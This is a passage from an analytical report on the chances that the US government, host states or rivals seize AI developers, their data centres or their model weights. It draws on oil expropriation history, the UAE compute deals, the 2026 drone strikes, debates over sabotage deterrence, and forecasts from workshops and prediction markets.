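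The two sides can also misjudge each other. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) studied 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries and showed that when a company does not know how much expropriation would hurt the government, even the best possible contract will sometimes end in expropriation. A developer that refuses an order similarly has to guess how much political damage a seizure would do to the government.

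### How an AI developer differs from an oil field

Unlike oil in the ground, a model quickly becomes outdated. If a model's usefulness to the state halves every six months, its total future usefulness equals only about nine months of use at the starting level. A government that copies the weights therefore has to use them almost at once, which may be enough in a war but is not worth much in a long rivalry.

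Copying a developer's weights is cheap, however. In the earlier case where Halden refuses government work, suppose a copy of its weights would be worth $150 billion before it became outdated, and taking it would cost $20 billion in compensation and $50 billion in political trouble. The net gain would be $80 billion, compared with $50 billion from orders that leave Halden in sole possession of its weights. A full takeover would be better only if it destroyed less than 36 per cent of Halden's value, so a government that expects mass resignations should prefer to take a copy and leave the company alone.

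Most of an AI developer's value lies in models it has not trained yet, which protects it from seizure as long as those models need researchers who could refuse to build them. Oil companies have tried to create similar protection by delaying their projects. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2022) reports that the oil majors' investment, production and tax payments came two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. The delay means that a government always has more to gain by waiting than by seizing the firm. Automated research would weaken an AI developer's protection by making its researchers less necessary, much as training local engineers let Algeria do without French ones.

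Vernon's argument applies best to compute. A company planning a data centre can bargain over taxes and electricity, but after construction it cannot move the building or the grid connection. This gives a government a strong reason to issue orders about compute, but only a weak reason to take ownership. An order reserving computing time for the state would give officials most of what they want without making them responsible for the debts, and the chips lose value as better ones appear.

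Competition between developers also makes seizure less likely, because a government that falls out with one developer can often buy a similar model from another, as the Pentagon did in February 2026. A government with only one oil field has no such alternative. In the condition, competition keeps *B* high even when one company refuses, so the developer most at risk is one whose models are far better than everyone else's.

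### The proposed triggers

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards directing frontier AI work itself or nationalization, and five that could make Beijing consider harder measures.

| Trigger | For | Effect on the payoff | Support from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a recognised threshold in hacking, biology, automated research or strategic planning | Washington | Raises *V* | Weak on its own |
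| Officials learn of a training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it | Washington | Lowers *B* | Weak |
| The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | Washington | Raises *V*, but also the cost of disruption | Moderate, if the firm also refuses |
| Geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough | Washington | Raises *V*, lowers *P* | Strong for war, weak otherwise |
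| An indispensable lab resists state guidance | Beijing | Lowers *B* | Strong, if there is no substitute |
| A serious safety or political incident | Beijing | Lowers *P* | Moderate |
| War, a Taiwan crisis or sanctions | Beijing | Raises *V*, lowers *P* | Strong for war |
| An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with other priorities | Beijing | Raises *V* | Little precedent |
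| Labs rely on offshore data centres, foreign clouds or foreign capital | Beijing | Lowers *B* | Strong |

War has the strongest record as a trigger for seizure. American seizures clustered in the two world wars, and Germany took control of Gazprom Germania within six weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. By contrast, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States founded NASA and a defence research agency and spent heavily, but it did not take over the aerospace companies. A Chinese breakthrough in AI might likewise bring American developers contracts and subsidies rather than seizure, at least while they were willing to accept them. The Sputnik precedent also makes Beijing's possible reaction to an American breakthrough look less alarming.

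The idea that crossing a capability threshold triggers seizure has already been tested to some extent. The Cairo Review describes Anthropic's Mythos as an early version of this trigger, because the company judged the model too dangerous for general release. The government responded with voluntary testing and an 18-day halt rather than seizure. The atomic bomb led to a state monopoly, but the government already owned the plants in 1946.

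Research on the oil industry gives some support to the idea that governments seize firms when they can no longer see what those firms are doing. Mahdavi suggests that private oil companies may exaggerate their costs to reduce their taxes, and that governments can press a company they own to report honestly. But a government that only wants information can demand reports, as President Biden did in 2023, for a small fraction of the cost of a takeover.

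An army that needs a developer's model every day has more reason to want control of the developer, but also more to lose if a takeover interrupts the service. The risk of disruption helps explain why Roosevelt usually left managers in place at the plants he seized. A government whose military depends on a developer would probably install overseers before it changed the owner.

The wartime record also suggests that a firm risks seizure if it resists when the state has no other supplier. Resistance may be risky even when other suppliers exist, because officials compare deals. Mahdavi writes that the Shah of Iran accepted higher taxes from Western oil companies in 1971 and thought the terms fair until the companies promised Arab governments a better deal. He took complete control of the industry in 1973. Once one AI developer has accepted "all lawful uses" terms, officials need a company that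 refuses them less, but they also have a reason to feel cheated by it.

A serious incident makes tough measures easier to defend. Beijing's 2018 takeover of the insurer Anbang fits this pattern, although the danger there was financial. The Manus case and the Dutch, German and British interventions more strongly support the trigger about foreign data centres and capital, because in each case officials were trying to keep an asset from leaving or closing. The Cairo Review's list for Washington has no close equivalent to this trigger, which looks like an omission. An American developer that tried to move abroad, or ran out of money while the armed forces depended on it, might well provoke a faster reaction than a new model would.

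### Seizures that do not pay

Kennedy's main objection to this reasoning is that many governments never made the calculation. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in the countries studied, 28 carried out 374 of the 598 acts. These 28 took foreign firms in every major sector, whether or not each seizure made economic sense. Typically, a nationalist leader had come to power through a coup or revolution, with the army's support, in a country where people resented their dependence on foreigners.

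Iran is Kennedy's best example. Before 1979 it had perhaps the most capable regulators of foreign business in the developing world, so on Kobrin's account it should have had little need to expropriate. The revolutionaries expropriated on a massive scale anyway, because they wanted to remove the Shah's allies, including the foreign companies. Kennedy considers whether this happened because the revolution had driven out the regulators, but argues that the new leaders saw expropriation as desirable in itself.

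That is convincing for Iran but less convincing as a general theory, because Kennedy selected the 28 governments for having seized firms in all sectors, which is what a government driven by ideology would do. The other 224 acts came from governments that seized firms more selectively, and their decisions may fit the payoff model better.

The model can account for political gains by counting them as a negative *P*. It can then explain President Roosevelt's seizure of the Salem tanneries, which was not meant to secure leather. But a forecaster who chooses *P* after the event can explain any outcome, so *P* is useful only if it is estimated from evidence available beforehand, such as opinion polls or votes in Congress.

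Fear causes a deeper problem, because a frightened government may mainly want to stop a developer or keep its models from someone else. It then gets what it wants even if *L* is 100 per cent and every researcher leaves. The threat of mass resignation is a developer's best protection against officials who want to use its models, but it does not deter officials who want to shut the developer down. Defense Secretary Hegseth's boycott could have destroyed Anthropic while his department was still negotiating with it, and Stalin's police shot the leaders of a rocket institute that the Soviet Union badly needed.

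In the 2008 estimates by Guriev and colleagues from oil data, a change of ruler also roughly doubled the odds of expropriation, about the same effect as an oil price 50 per cent higher than predicted. Most of the countries in the data had far weaker courts and legislatures than the United States, so the figure may not apply to a scheduled American election. Still, a new American president will take office in January 2029, and a forecast that runs past that date should not assume that the next administration will see the same advantages and drawbacks in seizing a firm as this one does.

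## Could a rival or host state take an AI developer's assets by force?

A host state can seize only the assets on its own territory, usually a data centre, and a rival state can seize very little without starting a war. American courts and investors can do little to deter either, but both have to consider how the American government would respond.

### What a host gains from a data centre

A host government that takes over a foreign-owned data centre gets working AI chips, which it may be unable to buy. It may also get model weights, because the machines that answer customers' requests need a copy of the model. It can also threaten to cut off the developer's computing capacity there unless the developer meets its demands. The strength of that threat depends on how much of the developer's compute is in the country and how long the developer would need to move the work elsewhere.

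Model weights are a weaker reason for a host state to seize a data center openly than they seem. If a local company runs the data center, the state can try to copy the weights secretly. Sending in armed police would instead give the developer a reason to delete what it could.

The best-known example is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) President Trump and the Emirati president attended its launch in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which will cost about $30 billion. Its first two buildings, with 200 megawatts (a fifth of the first phase and 4 per cent of the planned campus), were complete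 by early December 2026, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to the business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that by early 2028 the Abu Dhabi cluster will have the computing power of about two million of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. Epoch thinks OpenAI will use the cluster's chips but G42, an Emirati AI company, probably owns them. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. A seizure would therefore probably involve cutting off OpenAI's access rather than taking ownership of the chips, and a forecasting question about a change of ownership would miss it.

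The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that the deal allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a Commerce Department rule issued in July, sets the current terms. Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, can receive advanced chips without a licence. Everybody else in the country still needs one, including Emirati state-owned corporations. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and if they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

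These terms seem designed to keep chips away from China rather than to protect OpenAI from its host. The Emirati defence ministry is on the approved list, so it might not need a licence for the machines if it took them over. Washington's real protection is that it can change the list. Commerce issued the rule without public comment and with immediate effect, and could withdraw it the same way.

### What would limit the captor

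Large clusters need frequent repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most had hardware causes. A state that seized a cluster but couldn't get new parts would have to take parts from other machines in it, and would slowly lose capacity.

Captured equipment may stop working only slowly without spares, though. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western leasing companies cancelled their contracts with Russian airlines and asked for about 400 aircraft back. Russia let the airlines re-register the planes and keep them. The airlines kept most of the fleet flying for years by stripping some planes for parts and buying other parts through third countries. A captured data centre might similarly stay useful for a year or two despite a lack of spares. By then its chips would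 be well behind the best ones, whereas an airliner can fly for decades.

Remote shutdown has limits too. A developer can delete weights and cancel passwords from abroad if it acts before the captor cuts the connection, but the chips are harder to disable. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its products had no kill switch, so a captor with good engineers could probably wipe the machines and install its own software.

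The UAE has more to fear from losing future chips and from retaliation. If it seized the first gigawatt, it would probably lose the other four. The Commerce Department values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, over 30 times the cost of Stargate UAE, and a president could freeze much of it under emergency powers. The UAE also relies on American forces for protection against Iran. The threat to stop chip exports would weaken if another country sold comparable chips, and CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns that China is rapidly improving its own.

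The UAE can get much from AI developers by agreement. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed contracts in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A government that is a developer's landlord, customer and shareholder has little reason to take its assets by force.

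All this makes seizure by the UAE very unlikely while the alliance lasts, but that could change quickly, as it did with the aircraft leased to Russia. Russia kept them after the leasing companies had ended the relationship, when it had little left to lose. A data centre would likewise be most at risk after a coup, a break with Washington or an American order to stop serving the country.

### The strikes of March 2026

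Iran, rather than a host state, carried out the first military attack on these data centres. After the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces.

On 1 March, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its sites in the UAE. The next day, AWS said in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted their power supply.

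AWS warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments. Later in March, drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again. AWS confirmed the disruption to AFP but did not say whether there was new damage, and said it was helping customers move to servers elsewhere (Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026)). Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre, as cited in Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

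In September, AWS's website still listed disruptions in the region, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran captured nothing, but its attacks kept AWS, an American company, from fully using its sites for at least six months.

Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in April. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was now revising the campus's design. The UAE would probably spread the later phases around the country, add air defences and build some facilities underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience. The changes would protect the site against Iran, but a host that stations troops at a data centre to defend it could also use them to occupy it.

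### Why a rival would not storm a laboratory

Armed capture of American developers' assets is a serious possibility only abroad. The states that gained most from captured science in the 1940s already held the territory where they found it, but China, the rival analysts usually have in mind, has no prospect of holding territory in the United States. Most American frontier laboratories are in California, so China would have to cross the Pacific, defeat American forces at home and risk nuclear war. It would then need months of reliable power and cooperative researchers to get much out of a laboratory. A small raid could wreck equipment or steal a copy of some weights, but spies could attempt both at far lower risk.

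The most important of these assets belong to the developers' suppliers. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. An invasion or blockade would stop exports even if nobody damaged a factory. The factories rely on foreign machines, chemicals and software, so China would gain less from capturing them than other countries would lose. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML could disable the most advanced machines remotely.

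If a war over Taiwan stopped chip deliveries, developers would keep the chips they already had. But if a developer's compute normally doubled every year, a year without deliveries would leave it with half the compute it had planned. Such a shortage would make it easier for an American president to justify controlling the civilian chip supply under the Defense Production Act. The war is therefore more likely to lead the US government to seize American compute than to allow China to seize it.

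*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the AI race would also make that war more likely, by worsening existing tensions and raising the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait escalates. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

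### Theft, recruitment and detention

| Method | What the rival gets | Would the developer notice? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | One finished model | Perhaps not | Soon outdated; needs chips to run it |
| Stealing know-how | Help with later models | Perhaps not | Needs people who can use it |
| Recruiting staff | Judgement and experience | Yes, when they resign | Expensive; the home state may object |
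| Detaining travellers | A bargaining chip, perhaps some secrets | At once | Diplomatic damage; the employer cuts off access |
| Sabotage | A delay for the other side | Probably, but not who did it | Adds nothing to the rival's own abilities |

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. It might still have too few chips to compete using that model. Insiders can also take know-how with them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI hardware and software while secretly working with Chinese firms.

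The best measurement of what such theft is worth comes from East Germany, whose intelligence service ran informants in West German industry. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the information these informants supplied between 1970 and 1989 with changes in each sector's total factor productivity, which is the output produced from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was 40 per cent of the West German level, for example, it would have been about 35 per cent without the spying.

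That is a large return on espionage, but East Germany still remained far behind West Germany. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and it was greatest in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German frontier. These findings suggest that China would benefit greatly from theft, since one set of weights or one training method could be worth more than thousands of routine documents and China has engineers who could use it. A country without a strong AI industry would gain less. The estimate is observational, though, and could overstate the return if East German officials directed spies towards the sectors they were also trying hardest to improve.

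A rival can recruit a developer's staff to gain the judgement that documents leave out, and the developer's home state sometimes makes this easier. In 1950 the American authorities took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, because they suspected him of communism. They kept him in the country until 1955, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. The June 2026 order that cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from its newest models lasted less than three weeks, but a longer order could make foreign employees much easier to recruit.

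Detaining people is better for bargaining than for learning secrets. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Nine days later China detained two Canadians and held them until Meng went home in September 2021. No state is publicly known to have detained a visiting researcher to get a frontier developer's secrets. A detained researcher would know something useful about current methods, but that knowledge would go out of date, and the employer could cancel the researcher's access within minutes. China has used exit bans on its own AI founders, so visiting staff have reason to be careful.

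### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage has attracted more theory than the other methods. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that it could keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is the founder of a data company.

One argument is that rivals would try to stop any state from gaining sole control of superintelligence. That state might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, and they could not rely on a promise that it would not use them. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. According to this argument, rivals could stop it at present because training depends on huge, visible data centres, fragile supply chains and poorly secured laboratories. They could start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks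 and, as a last resort, physical attacks. If every government expects this response, none should gain by racing for sole control.

Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a country could advance without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. A victim might not know who had attacked it. Developers could rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. The attacker would also take a great risk, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

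Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI systems carrying out AI research without people is a usable red line. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for a rival to respond. They also don't think deterrence needs precise lines, since nobody has published exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring retaliation. They argue that attribution matters less because the sabotage is meant to stop a project rather than punish an earlier attack.

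The reply on attribution is good, but the reply on red lines is weaker. Developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, so outsiders would have to judge when people had stopped contributing to it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot reliably observe each other's progress. For example, a rival that counted a developer's data centres would not learn that the developer had found a better training method.

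A group of RAND researchers raised a different problem. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection and push it towards less alarming methods. That makes sabotage a useful way to slow a race, though the name of their theory suggests it would do more.

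The success of deterrence could also undermine it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The UAE's plans offer some early support for this worry. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that data centres were too large and hot to put underground easily, but a year later Emirati officials were considering doing so for some of theirs.

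The March strikes also weaken Wildeford and Delaney's argument that governments regard missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. But Iran attacked during a war, in countries without nuclear weapons, and is not known to have been trying to stop superintelligence. Attacking a laboratory in California in peacetime would be a far bigger step. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another RAND study, sets two conditions for such an attack (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). Leaders would have to believe that a rival's AI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent this without a general war. Few leaders could be confident of the second if the rival had nuclear weapons.

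Delaney estimates probabilities for the theory, with China as the saboteur and the United States in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. On his figures, the chance of the delay, whether or not the United States backs down, is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. Both figures seem high, given how uncertain it is that sabotage would work, and neither has a deadline.

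Some critics would rather make attacks less rewarding than threaten more of them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) argues for an AI industry that could survive disruption. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* shows why restraint is difficult. In its simplest model, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the two countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage.

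Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American laboratories, the US government would manage the danger more actively, even though private companies now make most of the decisions. A foreign attack could therefore lead a developer's own government to seize it.

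## What probabilities have researchers, forecasters and markets given?

Forecasters have published many estimates of the chance that the US government takes over an AI developer, but hardly any of the chance that a host or rival state seizes one. Estimates for a US takeover range from 3 to 78 per cent, mostly because they cover different events and periods. Some come from a handful of people betting play money.

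### Who controlled earlier inventions

A forecaster who knew nothing about AI could start with how often the US government controlled other important technologies when they first worked. In an exploratory count based on an unpublished list by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023, or 28 per cent. Control meant making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology succeeded. The fractions arise mostly because several organisations developed the same technology under different arrangements. The electronic computer, for example, counts as one-third government-controlled.

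The government controlled 5.37 of 15.5 innovations (35 per cent) during the two world wars and the Cold War, compared with 2.33 of 12 (19 per cent) at other times. It controlled 38 per cent of the innovations whose cost, as a share of the economy, would equal more than $1 billion today, and 24 per cent of the rest. Its share did not clearly decline over time, which is some evidence against the idea that government-led invention ended with the Apollo programme.

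These splits are fragile because only eight of the innovations were expensive, and the government controlled three of them. Reclassifying one of those three would lower the share to 25 per cent and remove the effect of cost. Even the overall figure of 28 per cent would have a margin of error from roughly 15 to 45 per cent if the list were a random sample, which it is not.

A reader also objected to how the list classifies inventions. The aeroplane counts as a private invention, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government in the Second World War. So does the decoding of the human genome, which the government started, directed and largely paid for. The list's defender replied that the classification depends on who the inventors worked for, and the Wright brothers did not work for the government. The reader answered that by this logic AI could never count as government-controlled,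 because the inventors of neural networks decades ago had little to do with the government.

The reader's objection matters a lot for seizure, because a state that seizes an AI developer takes a technology that already works. Private companies built commercial radio, and the Navy took it over in 1917. A count that stops at invention would include radio as private and leave out the takeover.

Another flaw makes the 28 per cent too low. The list includes the automobile of 1886 as a case in which the US government had no control. The automobile was a German invention that no American president could have controlled, so it is not evidence of what presidents do with American technology.

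*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) removes this problem by keeping only technologies developed in the United States. Its list has 35 innovations in five reference classes.

| Reference class | How they chose the cases | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Cost more than 0.1 per cent of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious technologies | A serious technical field was openly trying to build them | 63% |
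| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Many uses across the whole economy | 40% |
| Past AI systems | Widely cited and historically significant | 23% |

Frontier AI belongs in all five classes, so the table alone does not show which figure to use. The 78 per cent for megaprojects is probably the least relevant. Governments led most of those projects because nobody else could pay for them, whereas private investors are already paying for AI on that scale. The 23 per cent for past AI systems is probably too low, because many of those systems were cheap to build and had no military value at the time.

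None of the 35 innovations was a nationalization, meaning a project that began in a private laboratory and finished in a government one. The most common forms of government leadership were consortia and contracts with private firms. In the exploratory count, by contrast, contractors completed only 22 per cent of the government-controlled innovations. Much of this difference may come from how projects were classified. The Manhattan Project's scientists are counted as government employees in the exploratory count, while Anderson-Samways and Delaney use the project as an example of a consortium.

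### The workshop

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for probabilities. The experts had experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

The organisers used the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In a three-hour online session, each participant first wrote down probabilities and reasons alone. The participants then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms, looked at the historical data and discussed their disagreements. Finally, each gave a revised estimate, and the organisers averaged these. The method does not require the group to agree, so it suits a question that divides informed people widely.

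Participants had to imagine that AIR-10, an AI system that makes the best research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms, first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022 and other teams one week with the new system. Judges would compare the results without knowing which team produced them.

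The participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire AIR-10. As in the Halden example, the government must both decide when training starts and stops and get the finished model to use as it sees fit. A project would not meet this definition just because the president received daily reports on the training run and could halt it, or just because the government had a legal right to a copy of any militarily important model. It might meet the definition if the government had both powers.

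The average estimate was 34 per cent. Participants also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all available information, and these ranges averaged 11 to 61 per cent. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent. People who have worked in defence and intelligence may have a better understanding of what the government can do, or they may overestimate it. With groups this small, the gap could also depend on which of the 26 people invited happened to accept.

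The historical data had little effect on the participants' estimates. With equal weight on all five reference classes, the organisers' statistical tool gave 59 per cent, with a range of 21 to 88. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data, but initial estimates explained about 90 per cent of the variation in final ones. The 34 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects what the participants already believed about AI and the US government.

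Their main reason for expecting a government-led project was national security, especially if China seemed to be catching up. But four participants thought the government would prefer to support private developers, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had organised a project. The timing argument has become stronger since the workshop, because AI does more of the developers' research and the government still has no such project. But the participants gave their estimates before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, and some might now expect more coercion.

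Other forecasts from around the same time differed widely. Aschenbrenner had predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who in 2025 published a detailed scenario of AI progress, expected the government to control key training and deployment decisions at the leading developer by 2027. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also cite a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave a government project only a 13 per cent chance of developing the first "transformative" AI.

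### What the 4 per cent leaves out

The participants divided their 34 per cent among five forms of government-led project.

| Form | Probability | An argument for | An argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% | The government need not pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Single private contractor | 9% | Companies would get money and some legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
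| Government laboratory | 4% | It could hire staff from private developers | Government labs are far behind in chips and talent |
| Nationalization | 4% | A sudden disaster might call for fast action | Politically unpopular; staff might resign |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A quick response to an adversary's breakthrough | Companies already want to build the system |

The last two rows add up to 7 per cent, but this total does not measure the overall chance of seizure. Nationalization in this table covers only a project that moves from a private lab to a government one while it is under way, and legal compulsion covers only an order to develop the system. If a government seized a company the day after it finished AIR-10, the workshop would count the system as built by a private project, and the 34 per cent would not include the seizure.

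Several participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after somebody had built it. Three expected this to happen only once officials had seen the system's importance. Two made the same point about nationalization, because officials might not recognise which training run mattered until they saw the results. Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledge this limit and suggest acquisition after development as a topic for future research. They also note that the government may care more about later systems, closer to superintelligence, than about AIR-10.

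Other rows also include some coercive cases. A government that nationalized a company before the final training run began would count as using a government laboratory. If it nationalized two companies and merged them, it would count as leading a consortium. Only the contractor row is voluntary by definition, and even there the government may have pressed the company to sign. By the participants' estimates, the chance of a government-led project that involves legal force is therefore between 7 and 25 per cent, assuming AIR-10 arrives by 2035.

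The participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would run a government-led project, rather than a civilian body such as the Energy Department. The experts again thought a leading role for the national security agencies more likely than the forecasters did (53 per cent against 40 per cent).

### Metaculus and Kalshi

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, users submit probabilities without betting money and can revise them as events unfold. *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers control of any American AI company or project before 2029. The question opened in June 2025. The estimate was 20 per cent in late 2025, with 82 forecasters, and 23 per cent by June 2026, with 111.

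Kalshi is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40 per cent. One of its contracts pays out if the US government "has taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030. The price was 37 cents on 18 March 2026 (PredictMarketCap, *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*, 2026) and 40 cents in June (Octagon AI, 2026).

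Both questions cover much more than frontier developers. A defence agency's takeover of a failing drone-software start-up, for example, might count as a yes. Even if the forecasts are accurate, the probability for OpenAI or Anthropic should therefore be lower than the number on either site.

The Kalshi price is backed by real money, but so little that it is less reliable than it may seem. Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts traded, worth about $170 at 40 cents each. The price fell from 43 to 34 cents on 16 April and returned to 43 two days later with no obvious cause, and a single person could have caused both moves.

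A sceptic would earn little by betting against a takeover, so the market's price for one could stay too high for years. A contract that pays $1 if there is no takeover cost 62 cents in June. If the true probability of a takeover is 20 per cent, that contract would be worth 80 cents on average at the end of 2029. That is a return of about 7 per cent a year before fees and interest, and the market is too small to take a large bet.

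The Metaculus forecasts also have weaknesses. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) concerns whether the government will have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028, a much milder power than control of a company. In June 2025, its 18 forecasters put this at 10 per cent, half the figure for control of a company. The shorter deadline explains part of the difference, and a government might take control informally without ever having a formal veto. Still, one would expect the milder power to be likelier, since officials could get it without running a company. By June 2026, three people had forecast on another Metaculus question, about whether particular AI companies will be nationalized before 2030.

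### Manifold's many definitions

Manifold uses play money, called mana, and anyone can write a question. It therefore has many similar questions with different rules, which makes it more useful for comparing definitions than for finding a reliable probability.

The market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* had the highest figures. In September 2025, traders gave a 78 per cent chance of soft nationalization of at least one frontier developer before 2030, and a 47 per cent chance of hard nationalization. The same nine or so people were betting on both, with the same deadline, so the 31-point difference is probably due mostly to the definition of nationalization.

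The soft test is easy to pass because a company needs to meet only one condition in each of two categories of control, out of three covering management, operations and finance. A permanent government liaison with broad oversight authority would satisfy the management category, and compulsory cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry standard would satisfy the operations category. A bank or nuclear power company might consider this arrangement ordinary regulation, but a developer subject to both measures would count as softly nationalized, even though its owners would keep all of the shares and its directors could still decide what to train.

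Hard nationalization requires either majority ownership with voting rights or comprehensive control. The question gives four signs of comprehensive control, most of which must hold:

- all staff become federal employees with security clearances
- the government appoints or approves the executives
- all research is classified and government-owned
- the government is the only legal distributor of the company's products

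The Manhattan Project's contractors would have had trouble meeting these conditions, so 47 per cent is a remarkably high price.

The prices for individual companies imply that traders expected the government to take several companies at once or none at all. Traders put the chance of hard nationalization at 21 per cent for OpenAI, 25 for Anthropic, 19 for Google DeepMind, 30 for xAI and 39 for any other frontier firm. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80 per cent, but traders put it at 47. Dividing the sum of the five prices by 47 per cent gives an average of nearly three of the five entries taken, given that any takeover happens. In 2026, by contrast, nearly all the coercion has fallen on Anthropic.

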